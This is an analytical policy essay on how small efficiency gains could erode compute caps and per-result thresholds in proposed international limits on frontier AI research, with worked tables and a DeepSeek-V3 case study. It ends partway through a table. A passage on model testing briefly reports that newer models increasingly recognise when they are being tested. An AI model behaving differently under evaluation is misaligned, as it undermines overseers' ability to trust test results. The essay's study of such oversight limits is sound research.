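# Small Efficiency Gains That Add Up under Limits on AI Research

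## What an effect-based limit on AI research is

An effect-based limit on AI research is a legal rule that restricts research according to how much it improves AI systems, whatever its subject or method. The idea comes from proposals to halt or slow frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of these proposals start with computing power. Developers train a model by using large numbers of specialised chips to adjust its internal parameters on data. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes, called training compute and measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), strongly affects how capable the model becomes. Governments could plausibly cap training compute because AI chips are expensive, few companies make them, and a frontier model needs thousands of them.

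The most detailed draft of such a cap comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ceiling sits somewhat below the models of that year. The coalition would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip; sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in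 2025.)

### Why a compute cap weakens

A cap fixes how many operations a developer may use, but not how much the developer gets out of each one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models performance as a function of the compute budget and an "algorithmic efficiency" that improves over time. As efficiency improves, more people can afford a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect, and everyone's existing budget yields more performance, which it calls the performance effect. In the paper's example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper hardware explains part of that fall, but better algorithms alone halved the necessary compute every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

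If training is capped at 10^24 FLOP and methods improve 3x a year, the improvement after three years is 27x. A developer who trains exactly at the cap then gets a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when the cap began. A model that needed 10^24 FLOP at the start now needs about 3.7 × 10^22. After 4.2 years it needs less than 10^22, and the draft agreement would let anyone train it without approval or monitoring.

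In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes the same erosion as two problems for governments. Inside monitored data centres, the legal threshold has to come down. Outside them, small unmonitored clusters become enough for dangerous models, and in the extreme case a single consumer graphics card would be enough. Lowering the threshold as methods improve helps with the first problem, but the limit then covers more and more ordinary computers.

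This is the main reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. They call it the fast grind of algorithmic progress, and they add two further dangers. The first is that progress sometimes jumps, perhaps with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cut the necessary compute 7.2x, about two years of ordinary progress in one step. The second is that an approach outside today's deep learning might succeed with far less compute, in which case a compute cap would restrict very little. They are "not excited" about restricting research and consider it normally a bad idea.

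The cap also limits experiments, since they need chips too, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. It counted how many known innovations would have fit under various hypothetical caps. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that researchers developed around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models, on fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or with around 10^21 FLOP. Both figures are below the limits at which monitoring starts in the draft agreement. However, practitioners find that many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, and a cap does obstruct the large experiments. Barnett still expects that governments would need some research restrictions to hold back progress for more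 than a few months.

### How to measure an improvement

The size of an improvement is measured by its **compute-equivalent gain**, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise performance by the same amount. If a technique helps as much as using five times the training compute, its gain is 5x. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model to use a web browser.

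Improvements to training itself are easier to measure by how much they cut the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 6 × 10^23 FLOP to reach some test score and a new one needs 2 × 10^23, the gain is 6/2 = 3x. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures gains the same way, so a 2x gain lets a developer reach the same loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) with half the compute.

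**Effective compute** is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by the researcher Anson Ho, gives the formula:

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

Efficiency gains are measured against a fixed training method, called the reference recipe. Suppose a developer trains with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the cap, using methods 4x as efficient as the reference recipe. The run's effective compute is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the cap. A cap on raw compute would permit this run, but the same cap on effective compute would forbid it.

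The **log gain** is the natural logarithm of a compute-equivalent gain. Log gains add when gains multiply, so they can be summed to keep a running total. A 2x gain (log gain 0.69) and a 3x gain (1.10) combine to make a 6x gain (1.79). Three years at 3x a year make a 27x gain, with a log gain of 3.30. The transformer's 7.2x gain has a log gain of 1.97. Dividing that by 1.10 per year gives 1.8 years, which is the source of the phrase "about two years of progress".

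Legal use of these definitions would be difficult because the gain from many improvements depends on the scale at which it is measured. Ho describes a comparison in which the transformer's gain over the older LSTM design was 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16. A regulator who measured that change at the smaller scale would record about a quarter of the gain found at the larger one. Other improvements, such as layer normalisation, help about equally at every scale. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, raises a different problem. It can cut the small model's training compute enormously but gives no access to capabilities beyond those of the larger model, and Ho notes that the definition of effective compute partly breaks down in this case.

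### How fast methods improve

The 3x in the example above comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.83x a year. The estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. It is imprecise, and Ho's 2026 essay lists a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x.

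Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6x a year by its main method, according to the table in Ho's essay. A more direct method compares models in the same data that reached similar capability with less and less compute. It gave a median of around 10x and individual values from 2x to 400x, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable. Ho's best guess in 2026, including later refinement of models, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

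The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the same Aaron Scher. For each capability level, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median slope was 16x a year, and an average using his subjective weights was about 60x. His overall estimate was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. In the discussion under the paper, a critic objected that the method cannot be reliable when its results for single capability levels run from about 2x to many thousands. Scher conceded that nobody should trust the particular number, but replied that even the low end mostly exceeded the 3x he had believed before. The critic agreed that 3x is too low for this kind of progress.

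At the other end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6x a year for fixed data and fixed model size. The table shows how each rate would affect a constant cap of 10^24 FLOP. The last three columns are calculated from the yearly rate, assuming it stays constant.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Log gain per year | Effective compute at the cap after 3 years | Years until a 10^24 FLOP model needs only 10^22 |
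|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6x | 0.47 | 4x | 9.8 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3x | 1.10 | 27x | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6x | 1.79 | 216x | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10x | 2.30 | 1,000x | 2.0 |
| MIRI, Scher's expectation | 20x | 3.00 | 8,000x | 1.5 |

The estimates differ partly because people measured different things. Gundlach holds the data fixed, while Ho thinks that much of the recent gain came from better data. Scher measures catch-up, the speed at which others reproduce a capability with less compute once somebody has shown it. Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier because others can use distillation and already know that the capability is possible. Catch-up is the relevant rate for the access effect, but frontier progress, which is harder to observe, matters more for what a developer can newly achieve at the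 cap.

Researchers also dispute whether the trend would continue under a cap. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more at larger scale, and training compute for notable models was growing about 4.1x a year. If so, much of the apparent stream of new ideas is a few ideas applied with more compute. A cap would then stop part of the trend by stopping the growth in compute, and 27x after three years would be too high. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the conclusion depends on an extrapolation to 10^23. Ho also points out that capabilities kept improving in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which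 is hard to explain if progress depends on scaling.

The disagreement also matters to whether AI progress could feed on itself. Tadepalli (2026) models this question in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and finds that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer, more than all his other inputs combined. For a compute cap, 3x a year seems a defensible round number near the lower end of current estimates, but it describes years when research was legal and well funded. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the guess speculative.

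### Restricting by topic and restricting by effect

One way to restrict research by law is to name the subjects covered. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did this for nuclear weapons. Under the act, all data on their manufacture counted as restricted from the moment of its creation, unless a commission decided to release it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent. A physicist can tell before starting whether a calculation falls under the rule, without working out how much it would help a bomb-maker.

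The alternative is an effect-based limit, which names a result, such as a cut in training compute, and restricts any research that produces it. This matches the concern more closely, since efficiency gains from any source weaken a compute cap. It also leaves unrestricted the many papers on sensitive subjects that don't produce that result. But a researcher may learn the size of a gain only after running the experiment, when the knowledge already exists. To handle such cases, Scher and colleagues propose that each country set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. Someone would also have to specify the reference recipe, the performance measure and the scale of the test, because the measured gain depends on them, as the transformer comparison showed.

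Article VIII of MIRI's draft agreement restricts some research by topic, including decentralised training methods and advances in chip fabrication. It restricts training methods for general-purpose AI by their effect, and two published versions of this rule differ in an important way.

The version by Scher and colleagues restricts improvements in training methods that would "significantly" advance models' capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computing power needed to build such systems. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement repeats this wording. The article also covers only research that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence, and it expressly permits work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis.

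The other version appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. Article VIII of this version covers improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that "would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". It omits the words "significantly" and "dramatically" without replacing them. This version also lists AI paradigms beyond machine learning as a restricted topic, and the article contains no exemption for particular applications.

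To apply the version with size words, an agency must decide what counts as dramatic. If it chooses 2x, it adopts a per-result threshold, which restricts a result only if that result's own gain exceeds 2x. Ten results with a gain of 1.12x each are then all lawful, but their combined gain is 1.12^10, or 3.1x, which is a year of progress at the 2024 rate. In log terms, each result contributes 0.11 against a limit of 0.69, and the ten add up to 1.13. The total is the same whether one team cut a large gain into pieces to stay legal (splitting) or ten teams found the pieces separately without considering the rule (drift).

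Leaving out the word about size removes this gap, but the rule then covers every improvement, however small. A better learning rate setting that saves 1% of compute improves efficiency. So, on a literal reading, does software that runs an existing frontier model a little more cheaply, since the text mentions deployment and use. An inspector would struggle to tell a 1% gain from the ordinary variation between two training runs, and engineers who maintain permitted systems could hardly avoid making such improvements. Scher and colleagues want the research restrictions to be as narrow as possible, and a rule this broad is hard to reconcile with that aim.

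Even so, they lean toward the broad wording in their notes to Article VIII, where they write that the prohibition would have to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". The logic of the cap supports this, because small gains erode it as surely as large ones. The adverbs in the operative clause make it narrower than the notes.

Both versions give an agency some room to manage the problem. A Research Controls division would sort restricted research into work that countries only monitor and work that they forbid, and it could revise these categories as conditions change. Under the broad wording, it could put small improvements in the monitored category. Under the narrow wording, it could define "dramatically" or lower the threshold later. In either case, the division would still have to choose a threshold in place of the drafters.

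The drafters give numbers for training (10^24 and 10^22 FLOP) and clusters (16 H100-equivalents), but not for how large a research gain would be forbidden. Scher says his 2026 paper does not cover which research to restrict, Barnett leaves the exact scope open, and no other published proposal seems to give a number. The thresholds used below, such as 1.5x or 2x, are therefore illustrations that no drafter has endorsed.

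## How one large gain can be divided into small results

Splitting, unlike drift, requires someone who knows or at least expects the whole gain and chooses how to divide it. Suppose a team finds a set of changes that together make training 10x as efficient. A rule against results above 1.5x would cover the full set, but not six results of about 1.47x each, published in separate papers, even though they multiply to about 10x. Anyone who reads all six papers could then rebuild the restricted method.

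### How many pieces a threshold requires

The number of pieces follows from the log gains. If the whole gain is G and the threshold is T, the smallest possible number of pieces is:

ln G / ln T, rounded up

For a 10x gain and a 1.5x threshold, the team needs six pieces, because ln(10) / ln(1.5) = 2.303 / 0.405 = 5.7, which rounds up to six. The table gives the number of pieces for other gains and thresholds.

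| Threshold | Pieces for a 3x gain | Pieces for a 10x gain | Size of each piece if the 10x gain splits equally | Pieces for a 100x gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2 | 4 | 1.778x | 7 |
| 1.5x | 3 | 6 | 1.468x | 12 |
| 1.2x | 7 | 13 | 1.194x | 26 |
| 1.1x | 12 | 25 | 1.096x | 49 |
| 1.05x | 23 | 48 | 1.049x | 95 |

A stricter threshold raises the number of pieces but never makes splitting impossible. When the threshold T is close to 1, ln T is almost equal to T − 1, so halving the margin (from 1.2x to 1.1x) roughly doubles the number of pieces. This adds work, since 25 papers take more effort than six and probably involve more people. But the number of pieces grows slowly with the size of the gain, so a 100x gain needs only about twice as many as a 10x gain.

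Random variation between training runs can hide a 1% gain, which limits how far a regulator can lower the threshold. DeepSeek (2024) compared training runs in two number formats and found that their losses differed by less than 0.25%, which it considered well within the ordinary randomness of training. If doubling the compute lowered the loss by 3% (an illustrative figure), a 0.25% difference would match the effect of about 6% more compute, so one comparison could not distinguish a 1.05x gain from no gain. A regulator could average many runs, but it would have to pay for them.

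The table also assumes that each technique multiplies efficiency by the same factor whatever order a developer adds them in, but real techniques often don't. Suppose two changes each give 1.3x when added to the reference recipe alone, but 2.5x together. A regulator that measures each against the reference recipe would allow both under a 1.5x threshold. If it measures the later one on top of the earlier one, the later gain is about 1.9x (2.5/1.3), which exceeds the threshold. Other techniques overlap because they remove the same inefficiency, so a developer splitting a large gain among them would need more pieces than the table gives.

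### What counts as one result

Scher and colleagues restrict "improvements to methods" without specifying where one improvement ends and the next begins, so their draft agreement has no unit to which a numerical threshold could apply. They did anticipate splitting of hardware, and their text forbids countries to break up a chip cluster to avoid declaring it. They also wanted to prevent countries from dividing prohibited research among themselves. Their notes give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in another to operate chips in a third, and Scher and colleagues hold each country responsible for its part. But that provision covers only research that is already prohibited, so it would not apply to six lawful results, even if they were produced in different countries.

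A single result could plausibly mean a paper, a technique, a code release or a full training recipe. DeepSeek-V3 is a useful test case because DeepSeek described its training in detail and built the model largely from published methods.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, a model that contains many sub-networks and runs only a few of them on each piece of text. About 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek had published the expert design in a separate paper and used it in its previous model, DeepSeek-V2. V2 also had the same attention design, which compresses the information the model stores while generating text. For V3, the company added a way to spread work evenly among the experts, which it credited to another 2024 paper. It also adapted multi-token prediction, a method from Gloeckle and colleagues that trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens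 (word fragments) instead of one.

The company had ordinary reasons to work this way. It tested ideas on smaller models, wrote them up and reused the ones that worked. No rule limited the size of published gains in 2024, so it had nothing to evade. But a company that wanted to keep every publication below 1.5x might have left a very similar record, with related papers by overlapping teams and a final report that combined them. An inspector could not distinguish the two cases from the publications alone. Evidence of intent would be in internal records, such as those showing whether the team had measured the combined gain before it published the parts.

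If each paper counts as one result, authors decide how many results they have. DeepSeek's V3 report would count as one result, with a gain that included load balancing, multi-token prediction, low-precision arithmetic and communication software. The same material published as four papers would count as four. A threshold applied to whole papers could also restrict a review article that explained how to combine a dozen old methods, even if it reported nothing new.

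Authors cannot change the number of techniques by reorganising their papers, but specialists can disagree about what counts as one technique. DeepSeek's low-precision training combines a scheme for scaling numbers, a more accurate way of adding them and a choice of which operations to keep in higher precision. These could count as one technique or three. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3 and examines the paper that introduced each one, so its count depends partly on how authors divided their work into papers. It leaves measuring the gain from each innovation to future work, so it doesn't show which of the 17 would have exceeded a given threshold.

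A code release is more concrete than a paper, and software can compare two versions automatically. But much of V3's method can be implemented without released code. For example, its load-balancing rule lowers a bias term for every overloaded expert and raises it for every underloaded one after each training step. A competent engineer could write the code from that description. A developer could also divide a code release as easily as a paper, because software projects change through many small updates.

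The full training recipe is the only one of these units that a developer can't make smaller by changing how it publishes its results. To measure the recipe's gain over the reference recipe, the regulator would have to separate the effects of scale from those of method. DeepSeek, for example, attributes V3's improvement over V2 to a combination of better architecture, a larger model, more training text and better data.

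A recipe rule would assign the whole gain to whoever combined the parts. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* attributes five of the 17 innovations to DeepSeek itself, and that share may be too high, since developers are more likely to cite their own work. DeepSeek would have been liable for a gain that came mostly from other people's research, even though those people would have been free to publish it. The rule would also apply only after the parts were public.

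### Gains that divide easily and gains that do not

A large gain is easiest to split when it comes from several independent components. DeepSeek tested multi-token prediction and the new load-balancing method separately, each on models with about 16 billion and 229 billion parameters. Each method improved most of the benchmark scores. On the larger model, load balancing raised the score on a programming test from 40.2 to 46.3, and multi-token prediction raised it from 44.5 to 53.7. A team could publish two such components a year apart with no loss except the delay.

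These experiments also show that the size of a gain depends on the performance measure. Multi-token prediction hardly changed the larger model's loss on a standard collection of text (0.657 against 0.658), despite the large improvement in programming. The method would therefore count as almost no gain under a threshold based on loss, but might count as a large one under a threshold based on programming tests. Unless the rule fixes the measure in advance, a developer can report whichever gain is smaller.

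Low-precision training is hard to divide into small, useful results. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 theoretically doubles the speed of the main calculations on suitable chips, but it increases rounding errors. DeepSeek needed several measures together to control them. It scaled numbers in small groups so that one extreme value would not distort many others; coarser scaling made training unstable. It added up intermediate results at higher precision; in a preliminary test, the chip's usual method of addition had produced errors of up to nearly 2%. It also kept the sensitive operations in their original formats. A reader who had only one of these measures would get little of the benefit, because most of the gain depends on having all of them.

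Someone trying to split this 2x gain therefore couldn't divide it into four equal steps of 1.19x. Whether the threshold would stop publication is less clear. If a regulator measured each part alone against the reference recipe, each would show almost no gain (about 1x) and be lawful. If the regulator measured each part on top of the earlier ones, the last would show the entire gain. Only its author would then break the rule, even though that author may have done the least work.

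The size of the gain in this example also depends on how compute is measured. Low-precision arithmetic lets a chip do more operations per second, but the model still needs about as many operations, so the gain measured in FLOP is close to 1x. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 innovations across the Llama and DeepSeek models. Nine of them took negligible FLOP to develop, because they were mainly faster ways to carry out mathematically equivalent operations. A government that cares only about what a developer can achieve with 10^24 FLOP might ignore such gains, but they matter for small hidden clusters, whose owners could reach a given number of operations sooner.

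Some findings concern a single numerical setting, such as the best balance between model size and training data. Moving partway to the best setting may produce part of the gain, but a paper reporting that partial result would reveal most of the discovery. If the paper shows that moving halfway gives a 1.3x gain, any competent reader will try moving further. The paper would still count as a small result under the threshold.

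### Whether splitting defeats itself

A defender of per-result thresholds could argue that splitting a large gain into small results would not get around them. Each result has to be useful alone, or nobody would publish or adopt it. More results give inspectors more chances to notice the splitting. And the results have no combined effect until someone assembles them into a recipe, whose gain would then exceed the threshold.

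The premise that each small result must be useful holds for drift, since independent researchers have to find their own contributions worthwhile. It is much weaker for deliberate splitting, because someone who splits a method already knows that the whole works and does not need each part to show a gain. A rule that restricts gains would also allow a result with no gain. Usefulness matters more if the splitter wants strangers to rebuild the method, because they would have to work out which of thousands of published changes belong together.

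If the law restricts research as well as publication, a team that has measured a 10x gain has already broken it. Dividing the write-up would hide the violation, but the experiment logs and code would remain, and colleagues would still know. A team that never ran the combined experiment would have no restricted result, but it would be guessing that the parts worked together at scale.

Whether inspectors would notice the pieces depends on what they look for. Suppose they have a 5% chance of spotting each piece, independently of the others. Their chance of spotting at least one of n pieces is then 1 − 0.95^n, or 26% for six pieces, 49% for 13 and 72% for 25. On these assumptions, a stricter threshold would help a lot because it forces the gain to be split into more pieces. But smaller results probably attract less attention. If the chance per piece falls in proportion to its log gain, from 5%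 with six pieces to 1.2% with 25, the total stays at about 26%. In any case, a 1.1x result is lawful under a 1.1x threshold, so an inspector who spots one can act only after recognising that it belongs with others.

### Evidence from salami publication

Journal editors see a similar problem when researchers split one study into several papers to lengthen their publication lists, a practice called salami publication or salami slicing. In the survey reported in *Misconduct, Marginality and Editorial Practices in Management, Business and Economics Journals*, 51.7% of the responding editors had encountered it.

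Researchers report less slicing when asked about their own work. In *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, only about 8% of respondents admitted to it, though the true figure may be higher because people under-report their own misconduct. More than 35% thought the practice unproblematic or only somewhat problematic, although the question described it as being "at the expense of scientific quality". The paper offers a rationale for this view, that the scientific content is much the same in one piece or in several. That may be a reasonable excuse in a dispute with a journal, but it is the central problem for a per-result threshold, because the same content produces the same combined gain however it is divided.

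Researchers who search the literature for overlapping papers find fewer cases. In *Duplicate publications and related problems in published papers*, Le, Moran and colleagues examined 589 articles that three journals of oral and maxillofacial surgery published in 2010, and searched for overlapping work from 2008 to 2012. They found some form of duplication, which can include slicing, in 17 of the articles (3%). They searched by author name, as did Haworth, Anderson and Hong in *Duplicate Publication and Related Problems in the Pediatrics Literature*. This makes sense for salami publication, whose authors want credit for every paper. But it would miss papers published under unconnected names, and somebody who split a gain to evade the law would have a motive to publish that way.

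Comparing texts can miss a result that has been divided among several papers. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarises a 2006 study in which Kostoff used three text-matching techniques on the abstracts of articles about fractals and then read the suspect papers in full. Only a small fraction were redundant, but he regarded this as a lower limit because the search excluded papers that repeated the same ideas in substantially different words. It was far more common for a study that would once have made one comprehensive paper to be split into several, each covering a different range of parameters. None of these papers broke the letter of the rules on redundancy. Dividing a training improvement in the same way would produce papers that looked quite normal.

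Editors have to use judgement even when they can see the related papers. In *Advice for authors from the editors of Perspectives on Medical Education*, the editors accept that a research programme may need to analyse one dataset several times, and they tell authors to ask whether each new paper will differ significantly from the others. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* places the division of a dataset on a spectrum from justified separate analyses to inappropriate slicing. The flowchart that Wager (2016) developed for the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, puts salami publishing in the same box as legitimate repetition and re-analysis.

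Unlike journal editors, a government agency could demand code and experiment logs and interview staff, but it would also face people with much stronger reasons to hide what they were doing. If ordinary slicing is as familiar as the editors' survey suggests, a search for related small results would turn up many researchers who only wanted a longer publication list. These studies cover medicine, the social sciences and one branch of mathematics, so their figures may not carry over to machine learning, but they do suggest that shared authorship is the easiest sign to search for and that intent is hard to establish from the papers alone.

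### When inspectors can catch the assembly

The strongest premise is that someone has to assemble the small results by choosing compatible parts, testing them together and paying for a large training run. DeepSeek designed its communication software together with the routing of text to experts and the layout of its network. Before training V3, it also tested the low-precision method on two models similar in size to earlier DeepSeek models, using about a trillion tokens of text. Under the draft agreement, experiments on that scale would probably have to take place in monitored data centres.

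Scher describes a check in which anyone training on a monitored cluster would submit the training code, and reviewers (probably using automated tools) would confirm that every relevant method in it was already known. This would catch a group that developed a method in secret and then needed a large cluster to use it, but not a group that combined published methods, because each of those is already known.

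Reviewers could instead compare the code with a fixed list of methods from the day the agreement began. But the list would also exclude every lawful small improvement made since then, and there would be little point in letting researchers publish results that no monitored cluster could use.

Reviewers could also measure the efficiency of the whole recipe, but the result would depend on what they compare it with. If they compare it with the latest lawful recipe, a developer can add one piece at a time. Each new recipe is 1.47x better than the last, so each passes the 1.5x test, and the sixth is 10x better than the original. If they compare it with the fixed reference recipe, the developer fails after adding two pieces, since 1.47 × 1.47 is about 2.2x. That would stop the assembly, but it would replace the per-result threshold with a cumulative budget, which would also stop developers who had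 combined other people's improvements with no intent to evade anything.

Scher also lists a check that tests finished models for capability gains that their declared compute and methods cannot explain. This check does not depend on how many papers the methods came from. But inspectors need access to the model, so the check can't work on a project that stays entirely secret. Researchers also cannot use what went into a model to predict very well how capable it should be, and newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Scher therefore treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

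Outside monitored facilities, these checks are mostly unavailable. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster their agreement would leave unmonitored, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. They consider two years slow enough to make a prohibited run on such a cluster "somewhat impractical". A recipe 10x as efficient would need only 10^23 FLOP to match the performance that used to need 10^24, and the same chips could finish in about 73 days. That run would need approval, but inspectors would not be watching the cluster. A run of just under 10^22 FLOP would not need approval, and its effective compute would be close to 10^23 FLOP.

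Even when inspectors catch a group combining the small results, they stop only that group. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. Here the pieces would remain in the published literature, and the next group to combine them might work in a country that had never joined the agreement.

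## How much progress comes from small independent improvements

How much progress drift produces under a per-result threshold depends on the mix of small and large gains.

Two hypothetical years under a 1.5x threshold differ only in how many 1.2x gains researchers find, ten in year A and three in year B. In each year, researchers also find two 2x gains and have a one-in-five chance of finding a 10x gain. The threshold restricts these larger gains but permits the 1.2x gains, which multiply to about 6.2x in year A and 1.7x in year B.

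| | Year A | Year B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x gains | 10 | 3 |
| 2x gains | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of a 10x gain | 20% | 20% |
| Average gain with no rule | 39x | 11x |
| Gain that the threshold permits | 6.2x | 1.7x |
| Permitted share of the log gain | 50% | 23% |
| Years until a 10^24 FLOP model needs only 10^22 | 2.5 | 8.4 |

Both years are illustrations, not estimates. The averages are taken on a log scale, so a one-in-five chance of a 10x gain counts as about 1.6x. The rule blocks the same gains in both years, worth about 6.3x on average, so the difference between the years comes entirely from the small gains. A government that expected year B could probably accept a per-result threshold and review it every few years. In year A, efficiency would grow almost as fast under that rule as it would in year B with no rule.

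### Experiments on well-known techniques

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes a history close to year B. A team led by Hans Gundlach at MIT ran ablation experiments on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each experiment, they replaced one component with an older alternative, retuned the learning rate, and compared how much compute the original and modified versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

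| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the data before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of SGD (methods for adjusting the model's parameters) | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding (ways to represent word order) | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU (functions applied inside each layer) | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm (two formulas for normalising) | 1.09x |
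| Different schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05x |

No single change reached 2x. A 1.5x threshold would have restricted only the top two.

The largest historical changes behaved differently. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs at many sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9x at an easy loss target to 29x at a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 budgets, and estimated that 2023 methods needed 3,360x less compute than an LSTM at that scale.

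The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for 352x of this, and the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling accounts for another 3.7x. Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling are rules for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan's rule, from 2020, put too much into model size, and the Chinchilla rule of 2022 corrected this by increasing both equally. Everything else in the reconstruction contributes another 2.6x. In natural logs, the two large changes contribute 5.86 and 1.31 out of about 8.1, or 88%.

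This pattern favours per-result thresholds. Measured at that scale, both large changes exceed any threshold discussed so far. Mixture-of-experts designs, which the researchers estimate give a 2x gain, also exceed a 1.5x threshold. The remaining four improvements to the transformer are small, and together they gave a 1.33x gain between 2017 and 2023, or about 1.05x a year. At that rate, small improvements would take almost a century to weaken a compute cap a hundredfold.

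The reconstruction may have missed some drift. Its total is 6.5x smaller than the 22,000x that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. The MIT researchers suggest that better data, better tokenizers (programs that cut text into tokens), errors in their extrapolation or a long tail of unmeasured innovations could explain the gap. If the long tail explained all of it, small gains would have contributed about 1.19x a year over those eleven years, which is still less than in year B.

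### Why the 88% figure may not carry over

A regulator would have caught the change from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling only by testing it at a large enough scale. The paper's formula for the gain at any amount of compute gives about 1.0x at 10^19 FLOP, 1.2x at 10^20, 1.8x at 10^21 and 3.4x at 10^22. An agency that tested at 10^20 FLOP to save money would have measured a 1.2x gain and permitted the change under a 1.5x threshold.

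The extrapolation is also sensitive to the difference between two fitted exponents, one for transformers and one for LSTMs. When the researchers changed that difference by 25% and held the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP constant, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Varying it another way gave a range of 17x to 2,160,000x. The two large changes still accounted for most of the total in these tests, so the ranking seems more reliable than the estimated gains.

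The researchers ran no experiments on training data, and their history covers only pretraining and stops at 2023. They cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute about 10x, though these models cost much more to run.

The 88% share depends on growing training budgets, so once budgets reached a compute cap, further progress would have to come from new discoveries. A threshold would restrict only the large discoveries, so researchers who wanted to keep publishing would have a reason to look for small ones. Small gains would therefore probably make up more of the remaining progress than they did before 2023.

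### Gains that overlap

Small gains can also combine to less than their separate measurements suggest. The MIT researchers multiplied the individual gains in their study, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, and got 21.7x, but the modern transformer was only 7.9x as efficient as the LSTM. For the four improvements to the transformer alone, the product was 3.55x and the measured gain was 1.33x.

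They explain this by analogy with a car. A modern car with a Model T engine would probably perform worse than the original Model T, because the engine doesn't fit the other parts. Testing each component this way would overstate every improvement. Training methods also depend on each other. The Adam optimizer (the basis of AdamW) makes transformers more efficient, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

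The ten small gains in year A would give 3.4x instead of 6.2x if they fell short in the same proportion, in log terms, as the full set did, and only 1.5x if they fell short as much as the four transformer improvements did. But the size of the shortfall is uncertain. Those four improvements gave 1.33x according to curves that the researchers fitted across many model sizes, and 2.7x when the researchers compared individual training runs.

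Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found much less overlap. They trained two smaller versions of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. For each technique, they counted how many training steps the modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final loss. A value below 1x means the technique made training less efficient.

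| Technique | Gain, 50M parameters | Gain, 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
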